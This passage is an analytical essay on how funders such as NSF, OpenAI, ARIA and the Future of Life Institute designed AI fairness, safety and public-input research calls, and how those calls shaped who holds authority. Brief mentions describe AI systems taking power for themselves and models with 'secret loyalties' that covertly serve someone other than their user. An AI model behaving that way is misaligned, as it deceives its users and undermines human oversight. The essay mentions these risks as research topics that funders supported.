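The fairness programme drew criticism before it made any awards. In *Nature* in May 2019, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued that NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its selection process, and so weakening public research as a counterweight to industry-funded research. He was concerned about this as well as about whether Amazon would pick the winners.

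Under NSF's rules, its own staff managed the review and made the selections in all three programmes, but the partners' rights differed.

| Programme | Partners' role in the review | What partners could see before the awards | What they received afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI | None, not even as observers | Numbers of proposals and how reviewers had rated them | A licence to use the results, and project reports if Amazon asked for them |
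| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Observers | Proposals, unattributed reviews and panel summaries | Information from annual and final reports |
| ReDDDoT | None, and no plan to observe | Information about proposals under consideration, with unattributed reviews or panel summaries | A public acknowledgement |

NSF's selection rules were stricter than the Alignment Project's, which let each coalition member score applications by its own criteria. NSF also barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal. Amazon, the only partner that sold AI products, had the least access to the review.

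A partner kept out of the review can still influence the subject of the call. The safety programme built on the "joint goals" of NSF and its two partners, and Open Philanthropy recorded its $5 million grant to the programme under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. In the fairness call, NSF described fair AI as an important part of Amazon's AI work. Reviewers who never spoke to a partner still judged proposals against a problem statement that suited it. This is the critics' point about authority, and a fair panel cannot resolve it. But a shared goal is weak evidence that a partner changed NSF's mind, since the agency may have wanted to fund the subject anyway.

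Amazon's terms also affected how the results could be used. Under the NSF rules, grant holders had to give the company and the agency a free, worldwide licence to any inventions, which either could sublicense to others. They had to release their code under permissive open-source licences and, unless they won an exception, could not use the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share the changes. Amazon could therefore build the code into a closed product, as could its competitors. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, NSF defended the partnership by saying that technology companies would be able to apply the results quickly. That is a good argument for funding a method that reduces bias, which helps nobody until a company adopts it, but it is less relevant to a study that finds a company should withdraw a product.

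Amazon's role as a funder might have worried some applicants. The company paid its share of each project through its own agreement, which it managed at its own discretion, and it could require reports, calls and site visits. NSF said that any Amazon staff who advised a project would not try to control it. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that the award budgets on NSF's website leave out Amazon's share, so outsiders would have found it hard to see how much the company contributed to a project.

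### The end of the fairness programme and the cuts of 2025

The fairness programme ended before the Trump administration began cancelling research grants. NSF issued the last call in 2021, in line with its original three-year commitment, and has since archived the programme. If the last 13 projects kept to the three-year limit in the first call, most of them were due to finish by about 2025. The safety programme was also temporary. Its second and final deadline was in January 2024, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page is now marked "archived".

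NSF issued a second ReDDDoT call with different wording. HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies*, a commercial copy of the notice, lists a budget of $12 million for about 31 grants. The goal of empowering disadvantaged and marginalised populations became "empowering all Americans", and NSF wanted "broad" communities of interest instead of "broad and inclusive" ones. It still asked researchers to consider ethics and community values.

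HigherGov dates the notice to 18 April 2025, the day NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued a statement on the agency's priorities. The University of Utah's *NSF Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* listing gives 3 April as the opening date, so NSF may have chosen the new wording before the statement. It is unclear whether NSF made any of the 31 grants.

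In NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025), Panchanathan wrote that research whose impact was limited to groups defined by a legally protected characteristic, such as race or sex, no longer fitted the agency's priorities. NSF would still support research on those characteristics if they were "intrinsic to the research question" and the work matched its priorities. The agency said it was cancelling awards on subjects including diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice, and misinformation, and it did not accept appeals.

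Some of the cancelled research was close to the subject of the fairness programme. O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that one computer scientist had been studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. Miller and Zimmer (2025) spoke to Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder, who lost a grant for improving public understanding of AI. NSF gave her no official explanation, but she suspected the reason was the word "misinformation" in the project's abstract. It is unclear whether any awards from the three programmes were cancelled.

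COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025) counted 1,752 cancelled grants worth $1.4 billion by 21 May. Nearly half came from the directorate for science education. The directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, which had helped run both the fairness programme and ReDDDoT, had the next largest number. The safety programme belonged to the computing directorate alone, but safety research may also have lost grants, since AIP reports that the cuts affected every directorate.

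Courts later reversed some of the cancellations. Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* reported that by 29 August the volunteer project Grant Witness listed 1,552 cancelled NSF grants, with about $860 million unspent, and another 417 that NSF had possibly reinstated. Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* (2026) put the unspent money at $762 million in June 2026. This drop is hard to interpret because the project had changed its method and a new round of cancellations had begun.

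The cuts are also becoming harder to measure. Grant Witness (2026) reports that NSF had not updated its public list of cancelled grants since June 2025. In April 2026 the government suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, two of which a court had earlier restored. Suspensions do not appear in public grant records because they are not final decisions, so other universities may have had similar uncounted losses.

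Some of NSF's money for AI safety was probably still reaching researchers in 2026, because the larger safety grants could last four years. The commercial database GrantEngine lists one award, for testing methods on small autonomous vehicles, that acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support and ends in July 2027. NSF changes an award's end date when it cancels the award, so it had probably not cancelled this one when the database copied the record. This single record is weak evidence about the other awards, and new applicants cannot get money left over from an old call.

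### Would a combined call have protected fairness research?

Fairness funding elsewhere justifies a narrow alignment call only if that funding is available when researchers apply. Open Philanthropy's technical call closed on 15 April 2025, three days before Panchanathan's statement and two months after the UK government said AISI would not focus on bias. NSF's fairness programme had issued its last call nearly four years earlier, so a researcher whose study of unequal treatment was too far from Open Philanthropy's priorities could not have submitted it to NSF's programme instead.

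Putting fairness and safety in one call would not necessarily have solved the problem. A joint programme could also have expired on schedule, as the safety programme did. In 2025 NSF cancelled awards according to their subject, so a study of racial bias would have been at risk whichever programme had funded it. NSF said it was also returning new proposals that did not fit its priorities, sometimes after reviewers had assessed them. The rules that kept partners out of the review did not protect applicants from NSF itself.

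A combined call might have helped in a more limited way, by making it normal for safety researchers to report results for different groups. The hospital system's 84.5% detection rate for patients with darker skin is evidence of both unfairness and poor generalisation, and NSF's safety call covered "safe generalization in unseen domains". An engineer could therefore study and repair the sensor as a safety problem. The study might even have been allowed under the 2025 policy, because NSF gave research on human physiology as an example of work in which a protected characteristic could be intrinsic to the question. A study of biased hiring software would have had a weaker claim to that exception. The engineer would also have had no reason to ask why the hospital bought a sensor that worked badly for some of its patients.

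How partners pay may matter more than how funders divide the subjects. Open Philanthropy gave its $5 million to NSF to distribute, and the ReDDDoT partners also contributed through the agency, so if NSF cancelled one of those awards, the partners' share would stop too. Amazon had separate agreements, so it could have continued paying its part of a fairness project after NSF withdrew. For a researcher studying discrimination in 2025, that could have preserved half the project's funding, but she would have depended entirely on the company whose influence Benkler had warned about.

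## Calls on public input and concentrated power: OpenAI, ARIA and the Future of Life Institute

Three funders have written calls that treat a social question as the main problem. OpenAI asked how the public could help decide what its models do. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, asked how groups of people could agree on what counts as safe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked how to stop AI from concentrating power. These calls answer the complaint that funders leave such subjects out. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because a funder can pay for research on how decisions should be made and still make all the decisions itself.

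### OpenAI's ten experiments

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide, within the law, what rules AI systems should follow. It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and then decide by a transparent method. Each team chose a policy question, such as when an assistant may give medical advice, or whom an image generator should show when a user asks for "a CEO". Teams had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report about 14 weeks after OpenAI's planned date for choosing the winners.

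OpenAI limited the grants to questions about model behaviour, where it could change a model as participants recommended and compare the two versions. It left out where people use AI, how AI affects the economy and who shares the benefits, though it acknowledged that the public could have a say in these too. Participants could discuss whether an assistant should offer emotional support, but not whether OpenAI should sell it to schools. Their conclusions were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding", and OpenAI said that the answers mattered less than better methods of reaching them.

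Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries applied for the grants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the winners. About 1% of applicants succeeded, compared with 7% to 8% in AISI's two calls.

| Team | Method |
|---|---|
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | A chatbot presents scenarios and turns people's answers into "value cards" that they can review |
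| Case Law | Experts in workshops identify the considerations that matter in a set of scenarios |
| Inclusive.AI | People spread voting tokens over many statements to show how strongly they feel |
| Generative Social Choice | A mathematical method picks a few statements that represent the range of opinion |
| Collective Dialogues | AI drafts policy clauses, and people look for ones that opposing groups support |
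| Energize.AI | A process looks for proposals with strong support across polarised groups |
| Recursive Public | A similar search for proposals that polarised groups can support |
| Deliberation at Scale | People discuss AI policy in deliberation sessions |
| Rappler | Focus groups meet online and in person, using Filipino languages |
| Ubuntu-AI | A platform pays African creatives who contribute to machine learning about their designs |

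The choice of voting method can decide the result. Suppose 100 people vote on whether an assistant should refuse to give medical advice. Eighty mildly favour refusal and 20 strongly oppose it, so refusal wins 80 to 20. Now suppose everyone has ten tokens to spread over several questions. The 80 supporters put one token each on this question and the 20 opponents put eight each, so refusal loses by 160 tokens to 80. Both methods are defensible, so whoever chooses between them has considerable influence over the outcome. Every Collective Dialogues session included a minority like this, a few people who felt strongly that an assistant should never refuse certain questions, and majority voting produced rules they strongly disliked.

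The teams also found problems with who took part. Some reported that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how models behave. Most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. Rappler's team had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog and other Filipino languages because speech recognition worked badly for these languages. A company that relied on automated transcripts could miss the views of people its products already serve poorly.

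More encouragingly, every guideline that the Collective Dialogues process produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. But the team had designed the process to find points of agreement, and people agree more easily on general wording. One of the most popular clauses, with 85% average support, was roughly that the policy should be updated regularly as new issues arise. Few people would object to that, but it gives an engineer little guidance on what a model should say about vaccines.

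Two teams found that taking part made people more likely to believe that the public could help guide AI. This is a good result if someone acts on the public's advice, but otherwise it comes close to the "participation washing" that OpenAI's call had warned against, in which an organisation uses public involvement to make its own decisions look legitimate.

### Ten times as much for technical work

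In December 2023, less than seven months after announcing the democratic grants, OpenAI opened a much larger call, *Superalignment Fast Grants* (Aschenbrenner, 2023). In partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, the company offered $10 million for technical research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, so one large award could be twice the budget of the entire democratic programme. Applications were due by 18 February 2024.

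All the research directions that OpenAI listed concerned models, including how to interpret their internal workings, how strong models learn from weaker supervisors, and scalable oversight, which AISI's call also covered. With better oversight, people might be able to tell whether a model's code is safe to run, but they still could not tell whether an assistant should give medical advice to someone who cannot afford a doctor, because that depends on what risks people are willing to accept.

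The ten-to-one ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference in priorities, partly because of computing costs, as with AISI's funds, and partly because the democratic projects were short pilots. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that OpenAI later dissolved its superalignment team, so the technical work was not permanent either, despite its large budget.

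### What changed at OpenAI

When the democratic grants ended, OpenAI promised to form a "Collective Alignment" team that would build public input into its systems and run pilots with the grant holders' prototypes. In February 2025, it published a new version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), presented the new version as a response to outside feedback and further research. OpenAI also reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and said it wanted much broader public input in future.

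OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, provides the clearest evidence of influence. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choice. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

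OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into new rules. In one, a model studied them, proposed changes to the Model Spec and tested whether each change brought the rankings closer to people's own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. For instance, the researcher noticed that people would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

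OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest "based on principle or feasibility". It promised that the adopted changes would appear in the next version of the Model Spec, so public input did change a company decision, at least about the document's text. It is less clear whether public input changed a model, because OpenAI did not report a test of how models behaved before and after.

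The link to the ten grants is even weaker. Tyna Eloundou helped write the 2023 call and was a core contributor to the 2025 study, so some lessons may have carried over. But OpenAI did not mention the grants in its account of the study, and in its published accounts it does not attribute any change in a model or company decision to a particular team's result.

The study also fell short of OpenAI's own 2023 definition of a democratic process. Participants did not discuss the prompts with one another or decide anything. OpenAI chose the prompts, recruited only people who could read English, and never asked participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. It acknowledged most of these limits and added that decisions from a process with many automated parts might not have enough legitimacy.

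The 80% figure is weak evidence of influence, because recommendations that match a company's existing policy require no change. A company might already plan to follow 15 of a public panel's 20 recommendations and disagree with the other five. If it adopts two of those five, it can truthfully announce that it accepted 17 out of 20, or 85%. But the panel prevailed on only two of the five disputed points, or 40%, and the company chose which two.

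OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions, especially platform-level rules. Since higher rules override lower ones, the public had the least say over the rules that mattered most. There can be good reasons for this, because someone who ranks a single persuasive political message may not consider what happens if a campaign sends a million of them, each aimed at a different voter. OpenAI cited this danger of large-scale persuasion as something its study could not capture. But OpenAI also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that mechanisms such as collective alignment help "keep humanity in control", which claims more than a survey with an internal veto can support.

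### ARIA and the choice of acceptable risk

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally set out to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that monitor other AI systems and keep them safe. A gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of its surroundings and a specification of what counts as safe. It can then check for proof that a planned action meets the specification. The proof does not show whether the specification is acceptable to the people it affects, and mathematicians have no special authority to decide that.

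ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call on "sociotechnical integration" therefore invited economists, lawyers, political scientists and other social scientists to work on problems that included:

- how representative groups can deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk
- how to bargain between people whose goals and attitudes to risk are irreconcilable
- how society can hold those who use the systems to account
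- how organisations that develop the technology can be made to weigh the harm they might do to others
- how to share the economic gains justly and offset harms such as unemployment

ARIA wanted to adapt a tool from nuclear energy and aviation, the F–N curve, which shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Suppose an AI system could run an electricity grid in two ways. Under the first plan, small faults kill one person every year. Under the second, nobody dies in most years, but once a century a blackout kills 100 people. The average is the same:

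expected deaths per year = 1 × 1 = 0.01 × 100 = 1

Accidents that kill at least one person happen every year under the first plan and once a century under the second, but only the second ever has an accident that kills 100 people, so their curves differ. A proof could show that the grid stays within either curve. Choosing the curve means deciding which deaths to risk, and people who depend on electrical medical equipment might choose differently from people who maintain power lines.

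The call covered labour and fairness as well as risk. ARIA suggested that researchers could design insurance to compensate workers in particular occupations, and develop it far enough for insurers or pension schemes to take it up. But it excluded studies of Safeguarded AI's social impact, including any harm to workers, from the first phase and reserved them for a second phase worth £1 million.

ARIA also gave the results a clearer route into decisions than OpenAI had. It judged projects by their ability to shape how developers designed and deployed the systems. One possible output was a decision-making process that an organisation could write into its bylaws. ARIA had in mind a particular non-profit, which was to receive £18 million to develop the programme's machine learning. If the non-profit had adopted such bylaws, its managers would have had to follow them.

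ARIA divided the money much less evenly than the programme's aims might suggest. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for software infrastructure and human–computer interfaces had a budget of £14.2 million, while ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £5.4 million for the first phase of applications.

| Strand | Budget |
|---|---|
| Sociotechnical integration, first phase | £3.4 million |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | £14.2 million |
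| Machine learning, later cancelled | £18 million |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4 million |

The sociotechnical strand's first phase took about 6% of the £59 million, though social research usually costs less than building software.

ARIA leaves the choice of projects largely to one person. Its programme director directs the review and selection, after hearing from expert reviewers inside and outside the agency, and has to justify the choices internally. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the winners names six teams, the most that the call allowed:

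- Markus Brill of the University of Warwick, on combining people's safety preferences
- Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, on deliberation about specifications
- Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations, on governing organisations that develop advanced AI
- Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, on AI that follows the law
- Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang, on verifying safety without exposing private information
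- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, on better formal models of society

Most of these subjects concern who decides and how, so the awards followed the call's main theme. None of the titles mentions unemployment or sharing the economic gains. The people who design methods of public input seem to be a small group, since OpenAI had thanked both Ovadya and Lowe in its 2023 call.

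### A change of plan at ARIA

In November 2025, ARIA abandoned the machine learning strand. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities that the new organisation was supposed to develop. He thought he would probably have selected no team. When he mentioned this to the agency's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping at once. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call.

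The reason was sensible, and ARIA gives its directors this freedom so that they can respond to events. But the decision also removed the organisation whose bylaws the social scientists might have written. Petropoulos's project probably lost the most, because it concerns the governance of such organisations. ARIA had said that similar bodies could adopt the results too, but they have no particular reason to do so. The programme, which paid people to design collective decision-making, changed course after two conversations among senior staff, and Dalrymple's account does not mention consulting the six teams.

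The sociotechnical strand survived. ARIA later said on its *Safeguarded AI* page that a change of director would not affect the contracts, funding or objectives of the tooling projects, which include this strand. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, kept questions about preferences, accountability and the sharing of benefits, and added one about how organisations can trust each other's proofs. She moved the £18 million to tooling and described that part of the programme as fully funded.

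It is less clear what has happened to the £1 million for evaluating social impact. ARIA had expected to open a call for this second phase around late 2026, but Ammann did not mention it in her plan, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists only a cybersecurity call as open. If the second phase never happens, the programme will have funded designs to make AI beneficial but no separate evaluation of whether they worked.

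Ammann also thought that an early international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. Such an agreement might have applied a specification chosen by a representative group to every developer. Without one, each developer can decide whether to use the methods. She hopes that specifications will come close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That is a demanding standard, but it allows experts to estimate what the public would endorse without letting the public decide.

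### The Future of Life Institute's call on power

Communications of the ACM reported that the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call on AI offered $6 million in total for work in computer science, law, ethics, economics, public policy and other fields. Projects had to make AI "more robust and/or beneficial", not simply more capable. This wording could cover almost any social question, but it did not single out power.

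The Future of Life Institute's 2024 call, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, offered up to $4 million for projects to stop a few groups, companies or people from gaining most of the power in society. It defined power as control of money, labour and materials, of public attention, or of political authority. It described a government that uses AI for mass surveillance, companies that become more powerful than elected governments, and AI systems that take power for themselves. The call thus treated the critics' worry about companies and many alignment researchers' worry about uncontrollable machines as parts of the same problem.

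The suggested topics went well beyond model design and included AI developed under public control, the redistribution of income if human labour loses its value, legal action against abuses by AI companies, and assistants that serve their users' interests instead of those of the companies that supply them. The institute also doubted that free access to models would be enough, noting that today's technology giants had grown powerful even though open-source alternatives existed for most of their core products.

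Some critics would still have found the call unwelcoming. The institute advised against proposals that dismissed the rapid growth of AI's capabilities or the need for advanced systems to be safe. A sociologist who thought companies exaggerated AI's progress might have been a poor fit, even with a good plan for limiting their power. The institute also discouraged projects that only expanded existing efforts to prevent the concentration of power. A trade union that wanted to extend ordinary collective bargaining to AI companies would have needed to show what was new about its approach.

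Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel ranked them and could adjust their budgets. The institute then recommended the grants, but the legal grantor was the organisation that held the institute's donor-advised fund, a type of charitable account. The 13 awards averaged about $308,000 each if they used the full $4 million.

The nine awards the institute summarises cover a wider mix of work than either AISI or Open Philanthropy funded through their technical calls. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is investigating how AI developers gain influence over politics and the military. Two news organisations, CalMatters and The Markup, are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Other grant holders are measuring how AI helps governments become authoritarian, reviewing the law on mass surveillance, and working out when national security should affect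 competition cases against AI companies.

At least three of the nine are mainly technical. OpenMined is building a system that lets news organisations and other data owners keep control of their material and charge AI companies for each query. Mila, a Montreal research institute, is simulating social settings to test defences against AI manipulation. The Center for AI Safety used its grant to prepare its own call, on safeguards that users cannot easily remove from openly available models. Such a safeguard is close to a model property, but it serves a political aim here because, if open models were harder to misuse, a government would have less reason to leave the technology to a few companies. None of the nine summaries is mainly about workers, despite the invitation to study income and unvalued labour.

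The institute marks the programme's funds as allocated and announces no second round on its page. Longview Philanthropy has opened a call on a similar problem. Its *New RFP on extreme power concentration* lists 12 priorities, including the policies of leading AI companies, oversight of AI in government, and "secret loyalties", meaning models that covertly serve someone other than their apparent user. The call also funds individuals who want to move into the field, but not partisan projects or attempts to influence elections.

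### Consultation without authority

Applied to these calls, the critics' argument about institutional power is that funders consult people without giving them authority. A company or agency asks people what they think, but it still chooses the question, the participants and the method, and it can ignore the answer. This criticism fits OpenAI well. Participants had some influence over the Model Spec, but they could not make the company accept a proposal or even add a different question to the list.

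OpenAI answered in 2023 that workable methods had to come first. It hoped to build tools that could "more directly inform decisions in the future". The ten projects support this view. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, so a single binding vote might have fixed a rule that people no longer wanted a week later. The online participants were also unusually optimistic about AI, so a rule they chose would have applied to less enthusiastic people who had no part in the decision.

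The participants' right to bind anyone would also have been questionable. They were about 1,000 English readers selected by a company, not an electorate. OpenAI described its programme as a complement to government regulation, and a legislature has a much better claim to make rules for everyone. A critic could accept all this and still want the company to give up some of its discretion to a legislature or a better-chosen panel.

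The weakness in OpenAI's reply is that it sets no end point. The company wrote "at least for now" in May 2023, and more than two years later it called its survey the "first iteration" of the process. It has not said how representative a panel must be, or how stable its opinions must be, for the results to become binding. Any method will have some flaw, so without such a standard a company could keep improving its methods indefinitely and never have to follow the results.

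Advisory experiments also cannot test everything that matters about a binding process. OpenAI asked applicants to guard against manipulation by special interest groups, but a lobbyist has little reason to manipulate a vote that a company can ignore. Participants may think harder, or bargain differently, when they know the result will count. OpenAI would therefore have to grant a limited amount of authority to get some of the evidence it wanted before granting more.

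A company could start with a question where mistakes are easy to reverse. For example, OpenAI could let a representative panel decide how its image generator should depict "a CEO" and promise to follow the decision for six months. It could still overrule the panel if the rule broke the law or created a serious danger, but it would have to publish its reasons. Researchers could then see whether interest groups tried to influence the panel, whether its members still agreed with the rule after six months, and how often OpenAI overruled them. If the trial went well, the panel could move on to harder questions, such as medical advice.

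ARIA's experience suggests that such a promise should not depend on one organisation's plans. The agency came closer than OpenAI to offering real authority, because bylaws can bind the people who run an organisation. But the organisation did not yet exist, and ARIA was free to cancel it. A condition in a government contract or a duty in law would have been harder to drop.

The Future of Life Institute avoided the problem by funding people who do not need a company's permission. A reporter can trace an AI company's lobbying even if the company doesn't want to hear the result, and the competition research is meant for federal agencies that already have legal powers. These grant holders have no authority over AI companies either, and legislators and regulators may ignore their findings. But no single company can decide whether anyone acts on what the reporters find, as OpenAI could with its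 own survey.
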